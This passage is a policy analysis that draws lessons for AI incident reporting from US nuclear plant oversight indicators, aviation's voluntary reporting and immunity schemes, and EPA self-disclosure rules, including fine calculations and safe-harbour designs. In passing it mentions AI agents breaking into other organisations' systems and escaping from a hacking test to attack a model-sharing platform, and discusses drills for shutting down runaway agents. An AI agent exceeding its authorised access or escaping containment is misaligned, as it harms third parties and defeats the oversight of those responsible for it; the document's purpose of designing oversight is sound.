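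These figures don't predict how real companies would behave. The costs, profits and harms attached to each strategy are assumptions, and the simulation leaves out courts and lobbying. Some of the result may also be built into the model, because its precise rules clarify the limit, help firms adjust and copy each other faster, and change how much harm loopholes cause. When only the precision of the regulator's measurements changed, 37.6% of firms stayed just inside the limit, compared with 41.3% in matching runs with all the changes.

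The low harm under vague rules in the simulation is not a good argument for vague reporting laws either. A vague rule there mainly makes the legal limit harder for firms to find, but a vague reporting law also lets a company decide that an incident doesn't count, as SB 53's clause on deception does.

The simulation better supports adding outcome checks to precise rules. For example, a regulator could inspect a developer whenever its agent enters another organisation's systems, even if all the developer's indicators look good. The simulated check worked best when harmful conduct was easy to observe, so a real one would help with a breach that the victim noticed, but much less with a dangerous capability that had not yet harmed anyone.

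## American nuclear plants: a short list of agreed indicators

An American nuclear plant with a bad figure mostly gets more visits from inspectors, whereas an English hospital's chief executive could lose their job over a bad rating. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced this arrangement, the Reactor Oversight Process, in April 2000. The NRC chose a short list of indicators with the industry's help, wrote down how to count each one, and kept its own inspectors at every plant to look for problems the indicators miss.

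The previous system graded each plant in several broad areas. It had a reputation for being inconsistent, highly subjective and opaque, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Nuclear Regulation* (1997) that the NRC had let safety problems persist at some plants, partly because it relied heavily on operators' promises to make changes.

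### Seven areas and four colours

The NRC divides plant safety into seven areas, which it calls cornerstones. Four concern the reactor: preventing events that could start an accident, keeping emergency systems ready, keeping the barriers around the fuel intact, and preparing for emergencies. Two cover radiation safety, for workers and for the public, and the last covers security.

Operators report on 17 indicators across these areas every quarter. The NRC first gave them 14 days after the end of the quarter, then extended this to 21 after a pilot showed they needed longer to get the data right. It publishes all the results except those for security, which might help an attacker.

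Each result falls into a colour band. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains the bands and gives the limits for unplanned scrams. A scram is a rapid reactor shutdown that an operator or automatic equipment can trigger.

| Band | Unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours | What the NRC takes it to mean | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 3 | Normal performance | Standard inspections; the operator manages its own corrections |
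| White | More than 3, up to 6 | Outside the normal range, with a minimal loss of safety margin | Oversight may increase |
| Yellow | More than 6, up to 25 | A significant loss of safety margin | The NRC must take specific action |
| Red | More than 25 | An unacceptable loss of safety margin, though some margin remains | The NRC treats performance as unacceptable |

To calculate the figure, the operator multiplies the number of unplanned scrams in the past four quarters by 7,000, then divides by the number of hours the reactor was critical (sustaining a nuclear chain reaction). A reactor running 80% of the time is critical for about 7,000 hours a year, so the result is roughly the number of scrams in a year of normal operation.

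A reactor with three scrams in 8,000 critical hours has a figure of 3 × 7,000 ÷ 8,000 = 2.6, which is green. With the same three scrams in 6,000 hours, the figure is 3.5, which is white. Something similar happened at the Callaway plant in Missouri, which the NRC moved down a category after three scrams in 2020, a year in which it also ran for fewer hours than normal, according to the trade site GlobalSpec. A fourth scram turns the indicator white even at a reactor that never otherwise stops. Red would take more than one scram every 12 days of operation, and someone would presumably intervene long before then.

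### Where the limits came from

The NRC based the limit of the green band on the industry's record. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, supplied charts of each plant's highest recorded value on each indicator. The NRC then chose a limit that about 95% of plants would have met.

A more familiar method is to add two standard deviations to the average, but the NRC worried that the worst plants would raise the limit for everyone. Suppose 19 of 20 plants have two scrams a year and the other has 12. The average plus two standard deviations is about 6.9. If the worst plant had 22 scrams instead, the limit would rise to about 11.7, although no plant had become safer. The 95% rule gives the same limit in both cases. The NRC wasn't entirely consistent, since it used the average plus one standard deviation for two other indicators.

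The NRC used probabilistic risk assessment to set the yellow and red bands. Engineers list the ways an accident could begin, estimate the chance that each safety system then fails, and combine these into a yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. The yellow band for scrams starts at roughly the scram rate that would raise this chance by 1 in 100,000 a year, and the red band at the rate that would raise it by 1 in 10,000. If 100 reactors were all at the yellow limit, we would expect one extra core-damage accident every 1,000 years.

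The NRC couldn't connect every indicator to risk in this way. For unplanned changes in power, for example, it set a limit for green but left out the yellow and red bands. This was sensible, because a red band without a risk estimate would have implied knowledge the NRC didn't have.

The NRC set some limits by rougher methods. One indicator is the percentage of key tasks, such as warning local authorities, that staff perform correctly and on time in emergency drills. From inspection reports, the NRC inferred 51 failures in 1,410 attempts, a success rate of 96%. It then took the square root of the success rate as the standard deviation, got 9.7 percentage points, and rounded the resulting limit up to 90%. The NRC concedes that this may not be rigorous. By the usual formula, a plant with 120 attempts over two years would have a standard deviation of less than two points. The 90% limit is still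 reasonable, mainly because experts from the NRC, the states and the industry agreed that it was a high standard plants could meet.

### What the industry contributed

NEI tested a first set of indicators on 16 plants and contributed results from 12 operators' risk models. According to the NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance*, NEI also publishes the guideline that contains the counting rules, NEI 99-02, which it produces jointly with the NRC.

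Changes to the limits offer a small test of whether the industry's involvement made the rules too lenient. In March 1999 the NRC loosened several limits on how long safety systems could be out of service. Two of the new limits matched the industry's own goals for 2000. In January 2000 plants submitted their historical data, and by March the NRC had restored the stricter limits. It also cut the limit for unplanned power changes from eight to six, though it relaxed another limit from five to six for one type of reactor. The industry's involvement did less damage than it might have because the NRC could check proposed limits against figures from every plant.

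The NRC also overruled the industry at least once. A plant could do well in drills by using the same well-rehearsed team every year, so NRC staff proposed a second indicator, the share of key emergency staff who had taken part in a drill in the past two years. Operators objected that no regulation required this and that the indicator penalised plants with large teams. The NRC adopted it anyway, with a generous threshold of 80%.

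Together, the two indicators are hard to game in a harmful way. An operator can improve a poor success rate by scheduling extra drills, but the NRC sees this as an advantage because practice makes staff better prepared. An AI regulator could likewise ask developers to report both how often staff successfully shut down a runaway agent in exercises and what share of the people on call had taken part.

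The NRC rejected several other candidate indicators. A count of completed emergency training would have measured only activity, since people can attend a course and learn nothing. It rejected the share of corrective actions completed on time because plants defined "on time" differently. Both indicators would be tempting for AI developers and would have the same problems.

### Settling disputed definitions

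Even with a written guideline, operators and officials disagreed about particular events. An operator can submit a question, and once the NRC approves an answer, the ruling can go into the next edition of the guideline. *Archived FAQs* (2007) collects these rulings and runs to 170 pages. In one case, the operator PSEG argued that a scram shouldn't count because the indicator covers only scrams "while critical", and the reactor was no longer critical when staff triggered the scram.

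An AI regulator should expect more disputes over what to count than nuclear plants have had over scrams, because a scram is a much clearer event than an AI agent's "significant" uninstructed action. Publishing each ruling lets every company see how the regulator counted a competitor's event. It also prevents a company from privately adopting whichever interpretation suits it, as developers can do with "discovery" under California's SB 53.

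Some definitions remain unsettled. *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026), a paper for NEI, reports that four of the eight questions submitted since 2022 concerned one indicator, scrams with complications. These are scrams after which operators must deal with further problems, such as a loss of the normal supply of cooling water. NEI wants the NRC to drop the indicator because it depends heavily on plant design and the NRC already counts and inspects every unplanned scram.

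The indicator overlaps with the ordinary count of scrams, but that count does not separate routine scrams from dangerous ones. When the NRC tested it on past events, the indicator caught every scram serious enough to count as an accident precursor or prompt a special inspection, as long as there was enough information about the event. If the NRC dropped the indicator, the public would lose that distinction, even if inspectors could still make it.

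### When counting shutdowns might discourage them

Operators can scram a reactor manually when they think something is wrong. In 2000 some industry representatives warned that counting manual scrams could make operators hesitate. An operator at a plant that has already had three scrams may know that a fourth might turn the plant's indicator white. The NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) describes the concern but gives no example of an operator who hesitated.

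The industry proposed a replacement indicator that didn't mention scrams. It would have counted any unplanned shutdown in response to abnormal conditions that took the reactor from critical to shut down within 15 minutes, whatever method the operators used. The NRC tried it for six months alongside the existing indicator, and the pilot plants reported the same eight events under both.

NRC staff then checked the replacement against the 92 scrams that the whole industry had reported in 2000. It would probably have missed 13 of them, or 14%. A simple clarification would have recovered six, but nobody could find a simple wording for the other seven. The replacement also did not solve the original problem, because an operator worried about the count could delay a shutdown under either definition. The NRC (2002) therefore kept its definition of unplanned scrams and revised only a companion indicator,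 which during the trial had missed two events it should have counted. The indicator for scrams with complications replaced that companion in 2007.

I think the NRC was right to test the change before adopting it, since a plausible reform would have missed one scram in seven. But operators might still hesitate to scram, and the main protection against this is that a white indicator has mild consequences. AI developers might hesitate in the same way if a regulator counted how often they halted a training run or disconnected an agent. Counting the events that ought to lead to a halt, and separately recording how quickly staff acted, would be safer.

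### When nearly every plant is green

Under the 95% rule, the indicators flagged few plants from the start, and they now flag even fewer. The average number of indicators outside the green band each year was 86% lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014. GlobalSpec reports that 91 of 93 reactors were in the NRC's top category after the 2020 results. GlobalSpec's *Annual performance rankings released for US nuclear power plants* gives a figure of 87 of 93 for 2022. The categories also reflect inspection findings, so at least as many reactors would have been in the top category based on the indicators alone.

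Much of the improvement is probably real. The number of accident precursors, which the NRC identifies by fairly constant criteria, has fallen by about 60% since 2000. But a fixed limit becomes worse at telling plants apart as the whole industry improves. In 2000 there was roughly one scram per reactor, and the annual total since 2020 has been about half its level in the early years. Suppose that scrams happen at random and each reactor runs for 7,000 hours a year:

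| | Average scrams per reactor | Scrams expected at a reactor twice as bad | Chance that it leaves green in a given year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 2000 | 1 | 2 | 14% |
| Since 2020 | 0.5 | 1 | 2% |

A reactor with twice the average scram rate was always hard to spot, and now it would be rated green in about 49 years out of 50. The NRC could lower the limit, but that would risk a ratchet effect, and more reactors would be rated white by chance.

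In 1999, the NRC tested the indicators on 17 reactors that its managers had already rated. The indicators generally separated the best from the worst but did less well with the four average performers, which included Davis-Besse. Agreement with the managers' ratings was weak evidence of accuracy, because those ratings were the kind of subjective judgement the NRC was trying to move away from.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

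On 5 March 2002, workers making repairs at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity in the top of the reactor vessel (NRC, 2002). Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked nozzles, and the acid had corroded the steel. Argonne National Laboratory's *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* reports that in 1993 the industry judged this kind of damage unlikely because someone would notice the leak first, and that the NRC agreed.

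None of the NRC's indicators measures corrosion. The closest one tracks leakage of reactor coolant, but it counts only "identified" leakage, which is roughly leakage the operator has traced or collected. A slow leak that nobody had traced to the vessel head would not have counted. The indicators could therefore stay green while a hole grew in the reactor vessel. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports that the discovery of the hole surprised both the NRC and the industry.

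There were warnings elsewhere. Nuclear Engineering International reports that staff had to clean boric acid from the plant's air coolers nine times in 1999, after several years when no cleaning was needed. The owner, FirstEnergy, later acknowledged that its staff had recognised this and other problems but not their combined significance. An NRC resident inspector had also seen evidence of rust and boric acid on the vessel head during the 2000 refuelling shutdown.

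Having an inspector on site wasn't enough either. An NRC task force concluded that the plant's operator had not given safety problems proper attention, and that the NRC had not considered all the available information in its own assessment. The equivalent at an AI company might be engineers who repeatedly have to kill unexplained processes on a server. No list of indicators would include this, and an inspector who heard about it would still have to realise that it mattered.

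In its 2006 written testimony to Congress, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, GAO said that the NRC's difficulty in assessing safety culture, meaning how seriously a plant's managers and staff treat safety, was a significant shortcoming of its oversight process. The NRC was trying to fix this, but GAO reported that some industry officials worried the changes could make oversight unduly subjective, because safety culture is so hard to measure. Others expected the changes to give the NRC better tools for dealing with safety culture problems.

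### Why inspectors check the plants as well

The NRC never intended the indicators to cover everything. In its 1999 test, some of the worst plants had design faults for which no valid indicator existed, and the NRC expected inspections to find these. Inspectors grade the significance of their findings with the same four colours, and the NRC uses both these findings and the indicators to decide how closely to watch a plant. At least two resident inspectors work at each site, and specialists visit from regional offices.

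Inspection brings back some of the subjectivity that the indicators were meant to remove. GAO reported in 2013 that the NRC relied on its staff's professional judgement and that its regional offices differed in the problems they identified. The NRC responded with guidance and training, which made the regions more consistent.

Inspectors also check the indicators. Reporting them is formally voluntary, but every operator takes part, and NRC regulations require the submitted information to be complete and accurate in all material respects. Comparing reports with other records is still worthwhile because it can reveal discrepancies the NRC would otherwise miss. NRC staff once found that operators had reported 20% fewer safety system failures than contractors counted from the plants' own event reports, though the operators may simply have read the definition differently.

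In March 2026 the NRC approved changes that, with related measures, cut standard inspection hours by 38%. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said they "right-size our oversight program" (Nuclear News, *NRC adopts ROP updates*, 2026). Staff justified the cuts partly by the fall in non-green indicators, along with fewer scrams, precursors and serious inspection findings. The changes end the separate procedure for verifying indicators and move its important parts into other inspections. They also reduce the hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, which caused the damage at Davis-Besse.

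Green indicators are a poor reason to inspect less for problems that the indicators can't detect, even though the NRC has evidence for its view that plants have become safer and the resident inspectors will stay. One NRC employee told Nilsen (2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*) that inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find", including significant safety problems. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, pointed out that self-inspections overlooked safety problems before the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

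### What AI regulators would have to do without

The NRC could set its limits using years of records from about 100 reactors. With six frontier developers, one bad performer is 17% of the industry, so a rule that 95% must pass isn't useful. The developers' past figures also become outdated quickly, because a new model may be able to do things no earlier model could.

American reactors differ in design, and the NRC eventually replaced some general limits with measures that account for each plant's equipment. But they are all large reactors cooled by ordinary water, and a scram means much the same at each. AI developers have no equally standard event. One company's agents may work in a sealed network while another's handle customers' email, so the same number of blocked actions could indicate very different levels of danger.

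An AI regulator would also lack resident inspectors. SB 53 gives California's officials no right to enter a developer's offices, and the EU's powers to inspect models do not put an inspector on site every day. Resident inspectors are the easiest of the missing conditions to supply, because they require money, expertise and legal authority but no scientific discovery.

A settled model of how accidents happen would be the hardest part of this system to reproduce for AI. Nuclear engineers can estimate how much an extra scram raises the chance of core damage, although Davis-Besse showed that their assumptions could be wrong. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for an extra control incident at an AI company. A regulator could still set one limit for each indicator, based on what careful developers already achieve, and send inspectors when a company exceeds it. It should leave the more severe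 bands undefined until it has evidence of what they would mean.

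## Aviation: penalties, immunity and candid reports

Aviation has gone further than most industries in giving up punishment to get information. An American pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation can avoid a penalty altogether, while a nuclear operator that reports bad figures can expect more inspections. Aviation's record is therefore useful for judging a safe harbour for AI developers, which would reduce or waive penalties for those that report their own failures promptly and fully.

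### Two ways to report

American aviation has mandatory reporting for serious events and voluntary reporting for lesser problems. An aircraft operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, of any accident that causes death, serious injury or substantial damage, and of certain other events, such as a fire in flight. Airlines must also report some accidents and collisions to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, and neither operators nor airlines get immunity for making these mandatory reports.

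The voluntary channel began as a response to a crash on 1 December 1974, when a TWA Boeing 727 approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had thought the controller's clearance for the approach meant they could descend at once. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to TWA.

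The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Within months, the FAA arranged for NASA to collect the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Wei and Heim say reporters trust the system because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. They add that a regulator may be less willing than a non-regulator to solicit reports that make it look bad. The FAA also involved the industry early in designing the system.

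*Safe for Whom?*, a CircleID opinion piece by the pilot and former UN official Gabriel Accascina, describes a typical report. A controller told Accascina to "remain clear" of restricted airspace, but another radio call cut across the instruction and he thought he was "cleared" to enter. He flew through a corner of it without harm. A misunderstanding about a clearance had also contributed to the 1974 crash, so reports of harmless cases are worth collecting.

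Under the FAA's immunity terms, a pilot who inadvertently breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days faces no fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation from another source. TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines* (2026), a short commentary from a software company, lists crimes, accidents, deliberate violations and repeat offenders as exclusions. A repeat offender is someone the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years. The FAA can still record a violation when it waives the penalty.

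The reporting form includes a strip with the pilot's name and contact details. NASA's analysts may telephone the pilot with questions. They then date-stamp the strip, send it back without keeping a copy, and remove identifying details from the report before anyone outside the programme sees it. The returned strip proves that the pilot filed in time. However, NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the pilot's name attached.

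These arrangements leave pilots with little to lose by reporting. A report can't start a case against the pilot, because NASA doesn't tell the FAA who filed it. If the FAA opens a case on other evidence, the pilot can use the strip to avoid the penalty. A company that confesses directly to its regulator takes a much bigger risk, because it reveals an incident that might have stayed hidden.

According to Wei and Heim, ASRS has received over two million reports since 1975, or roughly 42,000 a year, and has provided information that no other source did. The total is a poor measure of how often mistakes happen, because a pilot who suspects that radar recorded a mistake has more reason to report it than one who thinks nobody noticed. It also doesn't show how many crashes ASRS prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same period.

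### The European version

The EU combines mandatory and voluntary reporting in one law, Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015. An employee has 72 hours to report a listed occurrence, normally to their employer, which then has 72 hours to inform the national authority, so the authority may hear about it six days after the employee noticed. If the company identifies a safety risk, it must send the authority a preliminary analysis within 30 days of the employee's report and, in principle, a final one within three months.

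The list includes events that could have caused an accident but didn't. European law has therefore long required aviation reports of some near misses, the kind of report that the Frontier Model Forum would leave to voluntary channels.

The regulation protects reporters under a principle called "just culture". Staff shouldn't be punished for honest mistakes that are consistent with their experience and training, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts remain punishable. Employers can't use a report against the employee who made it or the colleagues it mentions, unless the conduct was that serious. Governments must not start proceedings over inadvertent violations they learn of only through a report, although national criminal law can override this. Each country must designate a body to hear complaints from staff whose employers break these rules.

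Protection from employers is especially relevant to AI. Pilots fear losing their licences, and the FAA can promise not to suspend them, but AI engineers have no licence to lose. They are more likely to fear losing their jobs or shares, and a regulator can help only if the law bars the company from retaliating.

### When it pays a company to report

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how to set fines so that offenders report themselves. In a slightly extended version of their model, a company reports an incident if

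*r* + *c* < *p* × *F*

where *r* is the fine for a reported incident, *c* is the other cost of reporting, *p* is the chance that the authorities discover an unreported incident, and *F* is the total fine if they do. The other cost might include legal fees, lost customers and a delayed release.

California caps penalties at $1 million, while the EU's maximum is 3% of turnover, or $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. The two limits therefore produce very different values of *p* × *F*.

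| Maximum fine | Expected fine at a 5% chance of discovery | Expected fine at a 50% chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| $600 million | $30 million | $300 million |

Suppose there is no fine for a reported incident, but reporting would cost the company $20 million, mostly by delaying a release. With the $1 million cap, fear of a fine wouldn't persuade the company to report even if discovery were certain. With a maximum of $600 million, it would report whether the chance of discovery was 50% or 5%. If reporting cost $100 million, it would report at 50% but not at 5%. These figures assume that authorities impose the maximum fine for a single violation, which they may not do.

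Reputation also affects whether a company reports. Suppose that exposure of a concealed incident would cost the company the same $20 million plus another $30 million in lost trust. With California's cap and a 50% chance of discovery, the expected cost of silence is 0.5 × ($1 million + $20 million + $30 million) = $25.5 million, so reporting for $20 million is cheaper. With a 5% chance, silence costs only about $2.6 million. The risk to its reputation may be part of the reason OpenAI went public within days of tracing the Hugging Face breach, which the victim had already announced. The same reasoning suggests that companies are less likely to report incidents that no outsider has noticed.

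Kaplow and Shavell show that a government can reward self-reporting without weakening deterrence. It should set the fine for a reported incident just below the expected fine for hiding one. If a hidden incident has a 5% chance of being discovered and the maximum fine is $600 million, the fine for reporting it should be just under $30 million. The company expects to lose about $30 million either way, so it has as much reason to prevent incidents as before. The government saves the expense of investigating companies that report, and those companies swap a small chance of a huge fine for a certain, smaller one. If reporting costs a company another $20 million, the fine must fall below $10 million.

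A modest discount on the fine won't achieve this when discovery is unlikely. If a company that reports pays half the normal fine, reporting makes sense only if the chance of discovery exceeds 50%, even when reporting costs nothing else. At a 5% chance, the discount must exceed 95%.

A regulator also has to guess the chance of discovery, which differs between companies. Suppose developer A's agents work on customers' systems, so an incident has a 50% chance of being discovered, while B's work only inside its own offices, where the chance is 5%. A fine of just under $30 million for reported incidents would induce both to report, but it would cut A's expected loss from $300 million to $30 million and give A much less reason to be careful. Better detection by the government would allow a higher fine without discouraging reports. If audits or whistleblowers raised B's chance of exposure to 25%,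 for example, the fine could rise to almost $150 million.

The model also assumes that the company knows about its own incidents, which is another reason to pair a reporting duty with the monitoring duty discussed earlier.

### What happened when companies could confess

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered such a discount since 1995. If a company finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it within 21 days (originally ten) and corrects it, the EPA waives the part of the fine that reflects the violation's seriousness. A company that meets the other conditions but found the violation some other way gets 75% off that part. The EPA usually still collects whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. Repeated violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify.

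For example, suppose a factory saved $2 million by postponing maintenance, and the seriousness of the violation would normally add $10 million to the penalty. If the EPA discovers the violation itself, the factory pays $12 million. If the factory finds the violation through its own audit and confesses, it pays $2 million. If it finds the violation by chance and confesses, it pays $4.5 million. Ignoring other costs, confessing in the audit case is cheaper on average than staying silent only if the chance of discovery exceeds about 17% ($2 million ÷ $12 million).

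*Coerced Confessions* (2008), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if the authorities had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. The effect of enforcement is to be expected, since a recent inspection makes discovery seem more likely. It is also evidence against the idea that a regulator can get candid reports by being friendly and setting aside its enforcement powers.

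Disclosure also seems to have signaled real improvement. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that facilities that disclosed violations later improved their compliance with the law and their environmental performance. Regulators directed fewer enforcement resources at these facilities, which the improvement appears to have justified. But companies chose whether to disclose. Those already planning to improve may have been the most willing to disclose, and comparing them with similar facilities can only partly correct for this.

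In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel used records from 1993 to 2003 to study industrial facilities that had promised to police themselves. They found that facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them closely, and less likely if they had a poor history of compliance. An AI regulator therefore shouldn't relax its scrutiny of a careless developer just because the developer has admitted a problem.

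Alexander Pfaff and Chris William Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that the violations companies disclosed to the EPA were typically minor compared with those the agency discovered itself. Many of the disclosed violations concerned paperwork. AI developers might likewise report dozens of blocked agent actions but withhold the one that could stop a product launch, so a regulator shouldn't judge a safe harbour by the number of reports.

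### Punishing the incident or punishing silence

A law can penalise a company for its agent's break-in to someone's network, for hiding the break-in, or for lying about it. A fine for the break-in itself discourages the company from reporting it, while a fine for hiding it encourages reporting.

Adding a penalty for concealment to the penalty for the incident doesn't work well when discovery is unlikely. Suppose the law fines a company $600 million for an incident whether or not the company reports it, and adds a further fine *G* for concealment. If *p* is the chance that an unreported incident is discovered, silence costs more than reporting on average only if *p* × ($600 million + *G*) exceeds $600 million. At a 50% chance of discovery, *G* must exceed $600 million. At 5%, it must exceed $11.4 billion. Since no court is likely to impose such a fine, the government has to reduce the penalty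 for the incident if it wants the report.

Fines for false statements are easier to reconcile with candid reporting, because an honest company can avoid them. They should still allow for honest mistakes in early reports.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force has sent companies mixed signals about which conduct it would punish. According to MeriTalk, task force leader Jay Clayton said in October 2026 of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." His statement suggests penalties for the incident itself. That month the task force also called notification a critical national security duty, but RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* notes that it named no penalties for late reports.

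The limits on liability that it urged agencies to adopt in November would have the opposite effect. But they would last only 12 months, with a possible extension, according to Shorouk News, an Egyptian outlet relaying Bloomberg's account from one unnamed official. A temporary recommendation would do little to reassure a company whose regulator might act in month 13. A developer making the calculation above would have no reliable figure for either fine.

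### Negligence and victims

One objection to immunity is that it lets careless companies escape punishment. The FAA has a separate programme under which airlines can disclose violations and avoid fines, and Southwest Airlines' use of it shows the danger. In March 2007 Southwest disclosed that it had flown 46 jets without required inspections for cracks in the fuselage. An FAA supervisor then let it keep flying them for several more days. Inspectors complained, and the case reached Congress. The FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million in 2008, and Southwest agreed to pay $7.5 million the next year.

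Southwest's disclosure revealed the problem, but nobody then made the airline stop. A safe harbour should therefore protect a company only after someone other than the official who negotiated with it has confirmed the repair. Excluding reckless conduct and recovering the money a company saved, as the EPA does, would also weaken the incentive to be careless.

Immunity still lets some companies escape punishment. Suppose 100 AI incidents happen in a year and the authorities discover 5% of those that companies hide. Without immunity, nobody reports, and the government learns of five incidents and punishes five companies. With immunity, companies report 80 incidents, and the government discovers one of the other 20. It now knows about 81 incidents but punishes only one company. This is a good trade if officials use the information to prevent further incidents, but not if they file it away while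 companies take less care.

If the law keeps reports secret, victims may also be unable to prove what happened, for example when an agent stole their data. Justin Philip Flores, a reader of Accascina's article, doubts that lawmakers or voters would accept offering AI companies immunity after the containment failures of 2026. He also notes that air traffic controllers can see a plane without the pilot's help, while the public learned about AI incidents only when companies chose to disclose them. In the model's terms, aviation starts with a higher chance of discovery.

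A law can keep a safety report out of court while still letting victims use the underlying facts as evidence. American law prevents lawyers from using the NTSB's conclusions about an accident as evidence in a damages suit, but lets them use the facts its investigators gathered. An AI law could similarly keep a developer's confession out of court while giving victims access to the AI agent's logs and letting them question staff. It could also deny the safe harbour to any company that hasn't told the people affected. Many victims would then have more evidence than they do now, when they might never learn that an AI agent was responsible.

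This compromise doesn't remove companies' fear of lawsuits, because a plaintiff can learn from a good report which logs to ask for. In a survey of healthcare providers cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law shielded the reports from legal discovery, the process by which each side obtains the other's documents. Survey answers may overstate what people would do, but Wei and Heim also cite research suggesting that firms may deliberately keep fewer records if they expect a court to see them. A law that protects reports should therefore also specify which logs a developer must preserve.

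### A safe harbour for AI developers

The closest existing attempt to copy ASRS for AI is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), an industry proposal. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, including Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face, published a draft in August 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites ASRS as an example and promises to keep reports confidential and to focus on learning from them instead of assigning blame. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, breaches of confidential information and certain near misses, but would get no formal safe harbour.

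| Scheme | Who reports to whom | Deadline | What the reporter gains | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Individuals to NASA | 10 days, for immunity | No FAA fine or suspension; NASA removes their identity | Crimes, accidents, deliberate or repeated violations |
| EU Regulation 376/2014 | Staff to employer, employer to national authority | 72 hours each | No punishment for honest mistakes | Gross negligence, wilful violations |
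| EPA policy | Companies to the regulator | 21 days | 75% or 100% off the part of the fine for seriousness | Serious harm, repeated violations |
| SAFE draft | Member organisations to SAFE | Four business days | Confidentiality only | None, since there is no immunity |

SAFE's promoters are relying on security companies' habit of sharing threat information. An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been very little pushback. But companies that readily join a scheme may still hesitate to report an expensive failure. Wei and Heim report that some of the few railroads that joined the rail industry's copy of ASRS later withdrew because they thought it ineffective.

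Another Nvidia executive compared the software that runs an agent to a flight recorder, because it can monitor everything the agent does. The comparison fits accident investigation better than ASRS, which depends mainly on what people choose to report. SAFE would require members to preserve prompts and records of the agent's actions and permissions. These would help investigators, but they wouldn't give anyone a reason to start an investigation.

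SAFE also lacks an equivalent of NASA. Accascina notes that governments would be only "non-controlling observers" and that no international public body has a role. In the United States, CAISSI, the federal centre for AI standards, is the obvious candidate to receive reports, because it has technical staff and cannot fine anyone. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, and Moran's bill would have the Secretary of Commerce punish companies that fail to report. If the bill passed, CAISSI would need to be legally separate from the department's enforcement officials to keep reporters' trust.

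Anonymity would be much harder to provide for frontier AI developers than for pilots. The United States has several hundred thousand pilots, so a report that an unnamed pilot misheard an instruction identifies nobody. It has perhaps six frontier developers. If a report described hundreds of agents escaping from a hacking test and attacking a model-sharing platform, every competitor would know whose agents they were, even without the company's name. Removing enough detail to hide the company might also leave too little for others to learn from the incident.

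It therefore makes more sense to offer anonymity to individual employees, as ASRS does, and protection from penalties to companies. A large developer has thousands of staff, and a report about a skipped test could come from many of them. The receiving agency could withhold the employee's name from both the company and the enforcement authorities. This would protect people on small teams less, since a manager may know that only four people saw a particular log. Unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, barely exist in the AI industry, so an AI engineer who did face retaliation would have less support than a pilot.

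Accascina suggests keeping reports confidential and making the lessons public. NASA already publishes its database and a regular safety bulletin without identifying reporters. For AI, an agency could warn all developers that agents were escaping through a certain kind of software flaw, without describing the incident that revealed it. He would allow narrow, time-limited exceptions to publication, and wouldn't let the company involved decide alone whether publishing was safe.

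A federal agency offering a safe harbour can promise not to fine a developer, but that promise doesn't bind the European Commission or a customer who sues. Congress could restrict the use of reports in American courts. Without a clear statute, American judges have disagreed about how far to protect such reports. After a 1995 American Airlines crash in Colombia, a federal court recognised a limited privilege for reports that pilots had made to a confidential safety programme. After a 2006 Comair crash in Kentucky, another federal court declined to recognise one. If protection depended on which judge heard the case, a developer's lawyers would probably advise silence.

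To encourage honest participation without large fines, Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers joining a voluntary scheme pay a deposit, which they would get back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. A deposit of $100 million would put far more money at risk than California's $1 million cap. But a company that expected to hide incidents could refuse to join, so a deposit would work better as a legal requirement.

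Aviation's split between mandatory and voluntary reporting also transfers reasonably well to AI. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues) recommends starting with mandatory reports for narrowly defined severe events and voluntary ones for lesser harms. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) also favours combining different kinds of reporting. A legislature could fine companies heavily for concealing a severe incident, reduce the penalty for one they report promptly, and give full immunity for inadvertent near misses.

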